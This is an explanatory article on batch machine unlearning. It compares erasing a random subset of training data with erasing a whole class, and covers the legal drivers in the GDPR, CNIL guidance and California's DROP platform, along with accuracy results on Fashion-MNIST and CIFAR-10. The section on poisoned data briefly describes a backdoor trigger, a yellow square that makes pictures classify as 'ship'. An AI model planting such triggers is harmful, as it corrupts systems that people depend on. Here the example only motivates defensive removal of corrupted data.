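# Batch Machine Unlearning: Erasing a Random Subset or a Whole Class

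## What is machine unlearning, and what makes an erasure a batch?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned from some of its training data. Training works the data's influence into the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, so deleting the files is not enough. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015. According to *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026), most of the early work responded to privacy law, above all the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Batch unlearning removes many data points in one operation. These may be a random selection from the whole training set or every example of one category.

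### A classifier and its training data

Much of the research uses image classifiers, models that take a picture and pick one label from a fixed list. CIFAR-10, a public collection of small colour photographs, is a convenient running example. It has 50,000 training images, 5,000 in each of ten classes such as dogs, cats and ships. The training set is D = {(x_i, y_i)}, where x_i is an image and y_i is its label. In *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks*, Bui, Lu and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18, a network with about 11.2 million parameters, on these images.

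A loss is a number that measures how badly the model's output for an example misses the correct label; for classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability. Training searches for parameters w that make the average loss over the training set small:

L(w; D) = (1/|D|) Σ ℓ(f_w(x_i), y_i)

Here f_w is the model with parameters w, and ℓ is the loss on one example. The gradient of L consists of the rate of change of L with respect to each parameter, and it points in the direction in which L rises fastest. Training therefore takes many small steps in the opposite direction.

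### The retrained model as the reference

A request for erasure splits D in two. The erased set D_e contains the points to remove, and the retained set D_r = D \ D_e contains everything else. Many papers call them the forget set and the retain set. If A is the training procedure, then A(D) is the original model and A(D \ D_e) is the retrained model, which comes from running the same procedure from scratch on the retained set alone. An unlearning algorithm M starts from the original model, the data and the erased set, and returns a new model. Bui and colleagues write its aim as

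M(A(D), D, D_e) ≈ A(D \ D_e)

Exact unlearning replaces the ≈ with an equality. *Learning to Unlearn* (2026) defines this equality between probability distributions, P(M(A(D), D, D_e)) = P(A(D \ D_e)), where P is the distribution of models that a procedure produces. Triantafillou and colleagues explain that distributions are needed because training involves chance. Two runs with different random seeds start from different parameters, process the data in a different order and finish with slightly different weights, so there is no single retrained model to match. Bui and colleagues leave the distributions out because they assume that the loss has a unique minimum, which simplifies their derivations but is an idealisation for a deep network. In their own tests, the accuracy of ResNet-18 models retrained without one class varied across three runs, averaging 85.85% on the retained images, give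 or take 1.45 points.

Approximate unlearning uses an update that takes less computation than retraining and produces a model close to the retrained one. The general form in *Position* (2026) defines "close" using a chosen distance between the two results and a tolerance that the distance must not exceed. The distance can compare the models' parameters or only their predictions, which is a weaker requirement. *Position* also requires a precisely specified erased set. Without one, D \ D_e has no definite meaning, so a change in the model's behaviour may be useful, but there is no retrained model to compare it with.

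Retraining serves as the reference because a model that never processed a point cannot carry that point's influence, and nobody has to work out how the influence spread through millions of parameters. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) summarises two objections to this choice. Thudi and colleagues proved that training on two datasets with no points in common can lead to arbitrarily similar weights, so weights that look retrained do not prove that anything was removed. Goel and colleagues argued that retraining with different settings can produce a different distribution of models, so a mismatch does not prove that unlearning failed. Both objections count more against inspecting finished weights than against the definition, which fixes the training procedure A and compares whole distributions.

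Retraining large models is slow and expensive. *How to Cure Newton for Unlearning Neural Networks?* (Bui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports retraining times of about 61 seconds for a small network on 60,000 pictures of clothing and about 125 seconds for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Llama-2-7B, a language model, took 4,792 seconds (about 80 minutes) on news articles, for a single pass over the data that adjusted only about a million added parameters. The paper also cites a reported cost of over $100 million for training GPT-4. Experiments on CIFAR-10 stand in for models that are too expensive to retrain on request, because retraining on CIFAR-10 is quick enough that researchers can still compute the reference and compare.

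An update that takes less computation may leave traces of the erased points. A membership inference attack uses a model's behaviour to guess whether a given point was in its training data. In the basic version that Kurmanji and colleagues describe, the attacker trains a second classifier to tell the model's losses on erased points from its losses on test points. An accuracy of 50% is no better than chance.

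### Many points in one operation

Bui and colleagues define batch unlearning as removing multiple data points simultaneously, "whether it involves a random subset or an entire class". They give practical reasons for studying it, such as an owner withdrawing many records at once. The two scenarios come from Kurmanji and colleagues, under the names selective unlearning and class unlearning. Random-subset erasure and class erasure are plainer names for what Bui and colleagues study, and are preferable because the two papers use "selective" to mean different things.

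Kurmanji and colleagues took both of their erased sets on CIFAR-10 from class 5. Selective unlearning removed 100 images of that class, and class unlearning removed the whole class. Bui and colleagues instead erased a random 80% of Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, which came to 48,000 images from all ten classes. Their class erasure removed the 6,000 images of class 0. They chose a large random subset to see a clear change in the model, so their two scenarios differ eightfold in size as well as in composition. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines random-subset forgetting as erasing a set much smaller than the training set D, which excludes an 80% subset. Results under the same label can therefore be compared only after checking how many points were erased and from which classes.

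The word "batch" was in use before 2024. *Machine Unlearning of Federated Clusters* (2022) uses "batch removal" for removing multiple points within one request, and tests requests of 10 and 30 points. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) contrasts a "one-time batch removal" with a sequence of removals. "Batch unlearning" appears in *Langevin Unlearning* (2024) and *Certified Machine Unlearning via Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024), also for several points at once. In these works, "batch" refers to how many points are removed together, not which ones. Bui and colleagues explicitly group random subsets and whole classes under the term, and say in a footnote that they use it to contrast with sequential unlearning. Their 2026 paper instead emphasizes requests that a model owner collects and handles periodically. The 2024 wording is broader, since it covers one large request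 as well as many small ones.

Sequential unlearning handles requests one after another. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) writes the process as a chain of shrinking datasets,

D_0 → D_1 → D_2 → …, with D_r = D_{r−1} \ G_r

where G_r is the group of records that request r removes. What makes it more than a series of separate jobs is the starting point. Each update begins from the model that the last one left, so that approximation errors can propagate from request to request, as *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out.

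A batch erasure of the dog class from CIFAR-10 removes all 5,000 dog images at once. A sequential erasure could remove 1,000 images in each of five rounds, as Bui and colleagues did in a test on a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 class. The same 45,000 images remain either way, so an exact procedure would end with the same distribution of models, but an approximate one might not. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) makes the same kind of comparison for models trained on database tables, with deletion in "one-go" set against five smaller deletions. A sequence can consist entirely of batches, as the five rounds of 1,000 images do, because "batch" describes how much a single operation removes and "sequential" describes how operations follow each other.

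In batch unlearning, the batch is the set of examples to be erased, whereas a mini-batch in ordinary training is a small group of examples used to estimate the gradient for one update. Training uses mini-batches because computing the gradient over all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images for every update would be slow, and the images stay in the training set afterwards. Bui and colleagues used mini-batches of 100 images and ten passes through CIFAR-10, which works out at 500 parameter updates per pass and 5,000 in all. One experiment can involve both kinds of batch. *Certified Machine Unlearning via Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, for example, reports the removal of 100 points under various mini-batch sizes. One of the algorithms of Bui and colleagues draws its mini-batches, of 128 and 64 images, only from the retained set, so they contain no erased images, whatever the size of the erasure.

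### Same size, different content

In set notation, random-subset erasure of m points takes

D_e ⊂ D, |D_e| = m, drawn at random without regard to the labels y_i

and class erasure of class k takes

D_e = {(x_i, y_i) ∈ D : y_i = k}

A class is also a subset, so erasing a class differs from erasing a random subset in how the points are chosen. Li and colleagues erase random subsets of m = 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, which is also the size of one class. Either erasure removes 10% of the data and leaves 45,000 images.

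A random draw of 5,000 images takes about 500 from each of the ten classes, usually within 40 or so of that figure, and leaves about 4,500 in each. The retained set therefore still has thousands of dogs that resemble the ones removed. Erasing the dog class removes all 5,000 dogs and nothing else, so a model retrained on the remaining images has no example from which to learn what the label "dog" means. Li and colleagues describe the same contrast in the space of features that the network computes from each image, where the points of a random subset are scattered among similar retained points, while the points of a class form a tight cluster with clear boundaries.

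Many real requests would fall somewhere between these poles. On CIFAR-10 the counts might look like this, with invented numbers for the breed and the person:

| Erased set | Images erased | Dog images left | Left in the other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random subset | 5,000 | about 4,500 | about 4,500 each |
| Whole dog class | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 each |
| Half the dog class, at random | 2,500 | 2,500 | 5,000 each |
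| One breed of dog | 300 | 4,700 | 5,000 each |
| Dog and cat classes | 10,000 | 0 | no cats, 5,000 in each of eight classes |
| One person's photographs | 40 | depends on the person | depends on the person |

The need to specify the erased set exactly is clearest when that set is half a class. Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish two goals that are both called unlearning. "Untraining" removes only the influence of the given examples. "Unlearning", in their stricter sense, treats the examples as a sample of some concept and removes the whole concept. If the erased set is 2,500 of the 5,000 dog images, untraining aims to match a model retrained with the other 2,500 still in the data, while unlearning the concept aims to match a model retrained without any dogs. The two goals coincide when the erased set contains every training example of the concept, which is true of a whole class to the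 extent that its label captures the concept. The formula M(A(D), D, D_e) ≈ A(D \ D_e) describes untraining, so by that standard a request to erase half the dogs covers only those 2,500 images.

A subclass also lies within one label, but its members belong together, so in content it is closer to a separate class. *Towards Natural Machine Unlearning* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of sharks within the class "fish" in CIFAR-20, a dataset with broader categories. For both a subclass and half a class, D_e is a proper subset of {(x_i, y_i) ∈ D : y_i = k}, so the difference shows only in the retained data. After random fish are removed, similar fish remain, but after every shark is removed, the label "fish" remains with no sharks under it.

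Erasing several classes is a direct extension. For a set of classes C_e, the erased set is

D_e = {(x_i, y_i) ∈ D : y_i ∈ C_e}

*Erase at the Core* (2026) studies this case as a large-scale form of class erasure. When C_e contains a single class, the expression reduces to the earlier one. Bui and colleagues tried erasing two full CIFAR-10 classes (10,000 images, or 20% of the training data) over ten rounds.

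The records of one person follow neither rule, because ownership is a separate fact about each record. If o_i is the owner of record i, then the erased set for person p is

D_e = {(x_i, y_i) ∈ D : o_i = p}

*Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* uses user-level deletion of this kind as its running example, and also allows a group to hold one record or all the records of an organisation. Whether a user's data is closer to a random subset or a whole class depends on the person. A dog breeder's photographs would be part of the dog class, perhaps a single breed, while a tourist's might be spread over ships, birds and cars, much like a random draw. In face recognition, where each class is often one person's face, all the pictures of one person make up an entire class.

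## Why would anyone need to remove many points at once?

Bui and colleagues give three reasons, all in one sentence, why batch unlearning is a practical setting. A data owner may request the removal of many points at once. A class may stop being relevant, for example because of domain shift, a change in the data that a model has to handle after training. A model owner may also choose to unlearn periodically to save computation. The paper gives no real examples of these. Privacy regulators have documented large-scale withdrawals of data, and the French regulator explicitly allows periodic retraining, but there is less evidence for the argument about irrelevant classes. Bui and colleagues also leave out a fourth source of batches, training data that turns out to be wrong or malicious.

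### Data owners and the right to erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people require a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, to erase data about them. A request needs one of six grounds. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), a report from the board of European data protection authorities, lists them:

- The controller no longer needs the data for the purpose for which it collected them.
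- The person withdraws consent, and the controller has no other legal basis.
- The person successfully objects to the processing, or objects to direct marketing.
- The controller processed the data unlawfully.
- EU or national law obliges the controller to erase the data.
- An online service collected the data from a minor on the basis of consent.

The controller can still refuse to erase data under five exceptions, which cover freedom of expression, legal obligations and public tasks, public health, archiving and research that erasure would seriously impair, and legal claims.

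Some of these grounds can produce a batch without many separate requests. If a company collected a set of photographs unlawfully, that ground covers everyone in the set. One person who withdraws consent from a photo-storage service may have thousands of pictures there. Data owners can also be organisations. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, count copyright among the possible uses of unlearning, because the EU's AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models to respect rightsholders' opt-outs from text and data mining. A single publisher could have thousands of works in a dataset.

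The French data protection authority, CNIL, says in its guidance *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) that a controller must respond as soon as possible and within one month. The controller can take two more months if the requests are complex or numerous, provided it informs the person.

Most organisations seem to receive few erasure requests. During 2025, 32 authorities questioned controllers about erasure, and 764 controllers replied. The EDPB found that most of them had not received any requests in the previous two years, and that about 70% received fewer than ten a year. Public bodies sent 431 of the replies, and each authority chose whom to ask, so these figures may not hold for companies that train models on personal data. A controller that receives fewer than ten requests a year and has one month to answer each would seldom have several to combine,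 so its batches would come mainly from single owners with many records.

### California's deletion platform

Under California's Delete Act, a resident can send one deletion request to all data brokers, which are businesses that knowingly collect and sell personal information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Requests go through the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), run by the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy). Residents have been able to submit requests since January 2026, and brokers had to begin processing them on 1 August 2026. CalPrivacy's *Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP)* uses the word "batch" for the set of requests that a broker has to process first.

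CalPrivacy's *Processing DROP requests* sets out the cycle:

1. The broker downloads one or more of six lists of identifiers, such as email addresses, phone numbers, or names combined with dates of birth and postcodes. The identifiers are hashed, meaning that a fixed procedure has turned each one into a scrambled code.
2. The broker puts its own records into the same format and hashes them in the same way. In the example that the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Data Broker Registration and Accessible Deletion Mechanism* gives, the name Björn O'Connor-López becomes "bjornoconnorlopez" before hashing.
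3. The broker compares the two sets of codes. Where it finds a match, it deletes all non-exempt personal information about that person, including inferences, and directs its service providers and contractors to do the same. If one identifier matches several people, the broker stops selling and sharing their information instead of deleting it.
4. The broker reports the result of each request to the platform. At least once every 45 days it downloads a new list, which contains only new and amended requests.

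Because the obligation to delete is ongoing, the broker also keeps enough information to recognise people who have asked for deletion, so that it can check newly collected records before selling them.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 883* (2026) shortens the cycle to at most 30 days from 1 January 2027, as CalPrivacy's *DROP for data brokers* confirms. This cuts the time a broker can let requests accumulate by a third. The first download was exceptional because it could contain seven months of requests. A broker that fails to delete information faces a fine of $200 per request for each day of delay, so leaving 1,000 requests undone for ten days could cost $2 million.

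According to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026), more than 550,000 Californians had signed up by the beginning of October 2026, and more than 650 brokers were registered. For 70% of consumers, at least 100 brokers had deleted information. If that share applies to everyone who signed up, brokers had carried out at least 38.5 million deletions, counting each person at each broker as one deletion, or an average of roughly 59,000 people per broker. DROP is good evidence that large, periodic batches of erasure requests exist, but weaker evidence that anyone has to unlearn the data, because the rules concern a broker's records.

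### Periodic retraining

For trained models, the clearest support for periodic batches comes from CNIL's guidance on models from which someone could extract personal data. If the controller still has the training data, it can delete the relevant records and retrain, and it may do so "periodically in order to handle several requests for the exercise of rights" together. One retraining run can serve every request received since the last run, the saving Bui and colleagues have in mind. The controller must also give its users the updated model, if necessary by requiring them by contract to use only a regularly updated version.

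The deadlines limit how far apart the runs can be. Suppose that a controller starts a retraining run every T days, and that each run takes t days. A request that arrives just after one run has started must wait for the next run to start and finish, so the controller can meet a deadline of L days for every request only if

T + t ≤ L

With a 30-day deadline and a two-week run, T, the time between runs, can be at most 16 days. Extending the deadline to about 90 days raises that limit to 76 days. CNIL gives controllers some flexibility by suggesting that they consider filters when retraining is not planned or not possible in time. A filter blocks personal data in the system's output without changing the model.

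This permits the practice but does not show how many companies follow it. It also concerns retraining, which removes the data's influence because the new model is trained without that data. A controller could collect requests in the same way and apply an approximate update every two months, which would take less compute, but it would have to show separately that the update worked.

### Does erasure reach the trained model?

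Whether privacy requests create any need for unlearning depends on what legally counts as personal data. In California, the DROP regulations cover personal information "maintained in a data broker's records" and inferences drawn from it. Suppose a broker holds a woman's address, her purchases, and a score for how likely she is to move house. It must delete all three, because the score is an inference about her. The regulations do not mention the model that calculated the score, even if her purchases were among its training data. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Text of Proposed Regulations* (2026), dated August, keeps the wording about inferences. The rules also let a broker comply by deidentifying or aggregating information, and a company might argue that training a model on many people has already aggregated their data, which the regulations do not settle.

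A broader state law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, defines personal information. Since 1 January 2025, this definition has covered AI systems "capable of outputting personal information", according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2025). A bill called AB 1008 made this change. Mahoney (2024), in *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, advised the agency's board to support the bill. Mahoney thought the bill restated existing law, under which personal information in an AI system is already subject to deletion requests. An industry coalition disagreed and asked for a veto. In the coalition's letter, CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, wrote that treating AI systems as a format of personal data was "inaccurate and misleading".

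The enacted text leaves room for both readings. Francis, Do and Gray, in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, point out that an earlier draft referred to the "model weights of artificial neural networks", while the final version refers to AI systems and leaves the term undefined. A system can include filters and an interface as well as a model. The legislature's own analysis suggested four ways to comply:

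- filter the system's inputs and outputs;
- exclude the person's information from the training data;
- fine-tune the model so that it does not output the information;
- change the model's parameters directly to the same end.

Filtering doesn't change the model, and excluding the information affects only models trained afterwards. Fine-tuning and direct editing change the existing model, but they are meant to prevent certain outputs, which is a weaker goal than matching a retrained model. A CIFAR-10 classifier outputs one of ten labels, so it would probably fall outside the definition even if it had been trained on someone's photographs.

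European regulators have disagreed about whether models contain personal data. Francis and colleagues describe a 2024 discussion paper in which the Hamburg authority argued that large language models do not, because training turns text into abstract mathematical representations. Danish guidance from 2023 made a similar assumption about AI models in general. Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) report in *Models in the dark* that a later EDPB opinion warned that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. CNIL, the French regulator, accordingly treats large language models as generally containing personal data. The EDPB opinion and CNIL's guidance have weakened the position that erasure can never apply to a model.

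Even where the law applies to the model, the controller may not have to change it. CNIL weighs the sensitivity of the data and the harm disclosure could cause against the cost of retraining. If a public figure asks for removal from a large language model that draws on many public sources, the provider may in principle refuse because retraining is so expensive. If an insurance model reveals the settlement of a customer's claim, the company must in principle offer a solution. CNIL's position has softened. Its *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024) said that controllers should consider retraining unless it was disproportionate. The following February, its *AI and GDPR* (2025) emphasised that cost, technical impossibility or practical difficulties could justify refusal.

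### The case for excluding data from future training

Kota, a senior product manager at Microsoft, argues in *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining* that companies should respond to an erasure request by deleting the source data everywhere and excluding the person from every future training run, without changing the current model. Kota gives two main reasons. A company can guarantee and audit exclusion today, whereas unlearning is not yet reliable or verifiable enough to be a basis for compliance. Retraining would also do little for the person's privacy, since one individual's influence is spread over billions of parameters.

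The argument applies only if the original training was lawful, the request comes from a single person, and tests already show that the model is not memorising or leaking data. If any of these conditions fails, Kota accepts that "a planned refresh is back on the table". Kota also acknowledges that no enforcement case has tested the position.

Grasshoff and colleagues contrast CNIL, which accepts cost as a reason for refusal, with legal scholars who read the law more strictly. Juliussen and colleagues hold that Article 17 gives people a legal basis to demand full retraining, because no other method has a proven guarantee. That premise is too strong because, as Grasshoff and colleagues explain, exact unlearning algorithms also have formal guarantees, and some of them avoid retraining the whole model. Even so, if Article 17 requires removal from the model, the lack of a cheap method does not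 by itself show that excluding the data from future training is enough.

Judging the matter from the training data alone is also open to objection, because a model may fail to memorise a record that was in its training set and may generate information about a person that was not. Grasshoff and colleagues therefore conclude that a controller has to examine the model itself, case by case. This is compatible with Kota's requirement for tests but makes it harder to meet, because methods for detecting memorised data are unreliable and a low overall rate of leakage does not show that the model has forgotten a particular person. Grasshoff and colleagues also warn that controllers could escape their duties by claiming too readily that they cannot identify anyone in a model.

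However, unlearning creates its own privacy risks. An attacker who can query a model before and after an update can compare the answers to work out what data the controller removed. Grasshoff and colleagues cite attacks that recovered the erased data with high confidence. They also note that unlearning can worsen a model's performance as more data is removed, and that it is unclear how far this would excuse a controller from complying.

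For batches, the most important of Kota's conditions is that the request comes from one person. One image out of 50,000 is 0.002% of the CIFAR-10 training set, so removing it would plausibly change little. A batch of 5,000 is 10%. A controller could still tell each of those 5,000 people that their own share is tiny, but if it refused them all for that reason, the influence of a tenth of the data would stay in the model. A controller that receives requests on the scale of DROP therefore cannot rely on the dilution argument alone, although it could still argue that unlearning is too unreliable.

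The two approaches can also produce the same model. If a company excludes people's data and later trains a new model from scratch, that model is exactly the retrained model that unlearning takes as its reference. Exclusion then amounts to exact batch unlearning with a delay, and the dispute is about how long the old model may stay in use. This does not hold if the company builds its next model by updating the current one. Grasshoff and colleagues point out that a continually updated model depends on its predecessors, and through them on all the earlier training data. Excluding a photograph from the next update does not remove what the model learned from it in earlier updates.

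### Classes that are no longer relevant

A retired class raises none of these legal questions if the data are not personal, but it is less obvious why the owner would need unlearning. For example, a shop that uses a classifier to sort photographs of its stock might stop selling sandals. It could simply remove "sandal" from the classifier's possible answers, which takes no training and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Bui and colleagues do not explain why the shop should also remove the influence of the sandal photographs.

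The shop might want to remove the class because what the network learned about sandals makes it worse at recognising the remaining products. In that case, the shop would want better accuracy and could measure it directly. Or the retired class might consist of personal data. Suppose a face-recognition system at an office entrance has one class for each employee. When someone leaves, their class is no longer relevant, and the employer may no longer need their photographs for the purpose for which it collected them, which is one of the grounds for erasure in Article 17. Retiring the class and meeting the former employee's claim would then involve erasing the same data.

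Domain shift is also an awkward example of how a class becomes irrelevant. A whole class drops out only when the list of categories changes, but domain shift often changes what the members of every class look like. If the shop buys a new camera, its old photographs of shirts, bags and boots all become less representative, and the points worth removing are the old ones, whatever their labels. Marino and colleagues list out-of-date points among the data that unlearning might remove to improve accuracy. That supports a link between unlearning and change over time, but the batch removed would be defined by age.

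### Mislabelled and poisoned data

Corrupted data give a model owner a stronger reason to act, because they affect the model's behaviour and deleting the files does not fix it. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate and protected against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants training examples to change what a model does. For instance, an attacker might add pictures with a small yellow square in one corner, all labelled "ship", so that the trained model classifies any picture with such a square as a ship. Marino and colleagues propose unlearning as a way to meet both requirements. To improve accuracy, a model owner could remove the influence of data such as mislabelled examples, outliers and noise in medical data.

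Marino and colleagues argue that removing points to improve accuracy, unlike removing them for a privacy request, requires no privacy guarantee, and that the main test is whether the model becomes accurate enough. An update that leaves faint traces of a mislabelled image may be acceptable if the model now classifies similar images correctly.

Mislabeled points are hard to find. A person who asks for erasure can often help identify their own records, but no one gives the model owner a list of wrong labels. Suppose that 100 dog pictures are labeled "cat" and a check finds 80 of them. Even a model perfectly retrained without those 80 still learns from the other 20, so unlearning can meet its formal definition and leave the fault in place. Marino and colleagues report that removing only some of the bad examples has improved accuracy in some studies, while other studies suggest that it can backfire.

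The AI Act also has rules about the quality of training data. Marino and colleagues read them as rules about the dataset, which no change to the model can satisfy. They leave open whether a provider that has repaired its data must also remove the effect of the bad data from models it has already trained, a question also debated for privacy requests.

### What kind of batch does each reason produce?

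Experiments on batch unlearning mostly remove a random subset or a whole class. The reasons for removing data select points in other ways:

| Reason | What puts a point in the erased set | Closest experimental case |
|---|---|---|
| One owner withdraws | its owner | neither, unless each class is one person |
| Many owners' requests, handled periodically | its owner's decision to ask | random subset, but grouped by owner |
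| A category is retired | its label | whole class |
| Data become out of date | its age | neither |
| Labels are wrong | an error in labelling | random subset if errors are scattered |
| An attacker poisons the data | the attacker's choice | usually neither |

Erasing a whole class is suited to retiring a category, or to removing someone from a face-recognition system in which each class is one person. Erasing a random subset is suited to correcting scattered labelling errors, such as slips of the mouse. It would suit the errors less well if annotators regularly mistook wolves for dogs, because those errors would resemble one another.

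Pooled requests from many people seem to be the best match for a random subset, but they differ from one in two ways. First, people who ask for erasure are not a random sample. The EDPB found that customers seemed less hesitant to ask than employees or job applicants, and seven authorities noted that vulnerable people and their parents or guardians were overrepresented. Second, each person's records are removed together.

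When people chosen at random withdraw all their images, some classes can lose far more than others, even though nobody chose the images by class. Suppose that 1,000 people had each contributed 50 images to CIFAR-10, that each person photographed only one class, and that every class had 100 contributors. If 100 randomly chosen contributors withdraw, they remove 5,000 images. On average, 10 of the 100 photographed dogs, with a standard deviation of about 2.85, so the number of dog images removed averages 500, with a standard deviation of about 142. That number will usually fall within about 285 of 500, compared with within 40 if 5,000 single images were drawn at random.

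Most real owners would be less specialised than that, so the counts would be more even. Each owner's records would still resemble each other in ways that the labels do not capture. If someone photographed the same ship from twenty angles, removing their data would remove all twenty pictures at once. Removing a random tenth of all the images would usually leave about 18 of the twenty, and a model retrained with those would still recognise the ship well.

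## What should the model do after each kind of erasure?

A model retrained without one photograph of a ship will usually still classify that photograph as a ship, because thousands of other ships remain in the training data. *Parameter-Tuning-Free Data Entry Error Unlearning with Adaptive Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) gives the same explanation for aeroplanes in CIFAR-10. After erasing a random subset, the model should therefore classify most of the erased images as it did before, but after erasing every ship, it should no longer classify them as ships.

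Whether the erased data is a random subset or a whole class, the target is a model retrained without it. According to *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks* (Golatkar, Achille and colleagues, 2020), a model after unlearning should have about the same accuracy as the retrained one on the erased, retained and test images. The target accuracy on the erased set therefore depends on the retrained model and is not fixed at zero or any other value.

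For a random subset, the right value is easy to estimate. The retrained model has trained on neither the erased images nor the test images. If both come from the same source, they differ only by chance, so on average

accuracy of A(D \ D_e) on D_e ≈ accuracy of A(D \ D_e) on the test set

In *Towards Aligned Data Forgetting via Twin Machine Unlearning*, Niu, Ji and colleagues (2025) erased 100 random images from one CIFAR-10 class, repeated this for each of the other classes, and averaged the results. A retrained ResNet-18 classified 86.9% of the erased images correctly, close to its 85.3% on the test images. For two other kinds of network, the two figures were within 0.2 percentage points.

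### What retraining changed on Fashion-MNIST

Bui and colleagues measured both kinds of erasure with a small network of 20,728 parameters. These are the average accuracies over three runs, in per cent:

| Images | Random 80%: original | Random 80%: retrained | Class 0: original | Class 0: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased set | 88.85 | 85.43 | 85.95 | 0 |
| Retained set | 88.89 | 87.40 | 89.85 | 91.20 |
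| Test set | 87.84 | 84.88 | 88.38 | 81.29 |

After the random erasure, the retrained model had only 12,000 images to learn from, yet it classified about 41,000 of the 48,000 erased images correctly. Its accuracy was 3.42 points below the original model's on the erased images and 2.96 points below on the test images. Neither model trained on any test image, so the 2.96-point drop must come from the smaller training set. The remaining 0.46 points of the drop on the erased images could come from the original model having trained on them, but results varied by about that much between runs.

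Less data also meant less training. Bui and colleagues list 15 passes in mini-batches of 64 for this dataset, which amounts to about 14,000 updates on 60,000 images but about 2,800 on 12,000. Accuracy fell even on the retained images, although a network can usually fit a smaller training set more closely, and the smaller number of updates may be why. An 80% erasure is an extreme case. When Schoepf and colleagues erased a random sample from CIFAR-10, a retrained ResNet-18 classified 94.1% of the sample correctly, compared with 95.3% for the original, and the results varied by about two points between runs.

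With class 0 erased, accuracy on the erased set fell from 85.95% to exactly zero. Bui and colleagues explain that the retrained model no longer learns to classify that class. The loss function shows why this holds even if the network keeps an output for class 0. Let z_k be the network's raw score for class k, and p_k the probability that it computes from the scores. For the cross-entropy loss,

∂ℓ/∂z_k = p_k − 1 if k is the correct label, and p_k otherwise

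Class 0 is never the correct label in the retained set, so the derivative with respect to z_0 is always p_0, which is positive. Every training image therefore pushes the score for class 0 down.

The fall in test accuracy, from 88.38% to 81.29%, looks like serious damage but is not. The test set still covers all ten classes, with 1,000 images in each, and the retrained model gets every image of class 0 wrong. No model that never outputs class 0 can score above 90% on this test. On the other nine classes, the retrained model's accuracy is

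81.29 / 0.9 ≈ 90.3%

If the original model did as well on the test images of class 0 as on the training images, its accuracy on the other nine classes was probably about 88.7%. The retrained model therefore handled those nine classes at least as well. It may have improved slightly, because the T-shirts and tops in class 0 are easy to confuse with the shirts in another class.

### When doing nothing looks almost right

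Accuracy counts only whether the top answer is correct. Bui and colleagues also compared the full set of probabilities that the models gave for each erased image, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two sets of probabilities p and q with average m = (p + q)/2, it is

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. JS is zero when p and q are identical and reaches about 0.69 when they have nothing in common.

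The divergence between the original and the retrained model was 0.001 for the random subset and 0.021 for the class. Even 0.021 seems low for two models that disagree about most of the erased images, so the paper may have averaged over the ten outputs as well as over the images. The divergence was roughly twenty times as large for the class, and this ratio is more informative than either number, although rounding makes its exact value uncertain.

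A model owner asked to erase the random 80% could therefore do nothing and still appear to have nearly succeeded. The untouched model was 3.42 points from the target on the erased set, and its predictions were almost the same as the retrained model's. It would pass any check that compares average predictions and tolerates a divergence of 0.002. Doing nothing would fail for class 0, because the untouched model still recognised about 5,160 of the 6,000 erased images when it should have recognised none.

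The untouched model looks worse the more closely it fits its training data. The small Fashion-MNIST network was only about one point more accurate on its training images than on test images. The ResNet-18 in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2024) classified 100% of its CIFAR-10 training images correctly but only 84.4% of the test images. If someone erased a small random subset from its training data, the retrained model should classify about 84% of the erased images correctly, so the untouched model would be about 16 points too accurate on them.

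### Memorisation

A correct answer on a training image can come from what the model learned from similar images or from that image itself. Memorisation is the part that depends on the image itself having been in the training data. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, use this definition for example i:

mem(A, D, i) = Pr[f(x_i) = y_i] for f trained on D − Pr[f(x_i) = y_i] for f trained on D without example i

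The probabilities are over the random choices made in training. If 99% of models trained with an ordinary picture of a ship classify it correctly, and 98% of models trained without it do too, the picture's score is 0.01. If a picture of a dog is mislabeled "cat", and 97% of models trained with it output "cat" but only 2% of models trained without it do, its score is 0.95.

Applying the definition directly would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 models, each on a random 70% of CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes. For every image, they compared the models that had trained on it with those that had not. Retraining after erasing a random 30% of the data would produce the same kind of model, so the method directly measures how random-subset erasure affects each image.

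Averaged over all images, this estimate is the accuracy on images used in training minus the accuracy on images left out. That is roughly the gap between training and test accuracy, which was about one percentage point for the Fashion-MNIST network and 16 for the ResNet-18 of Zhao and colleagues. When average memorisation is low, an untouched model therefore looks almost right after a random erasure.

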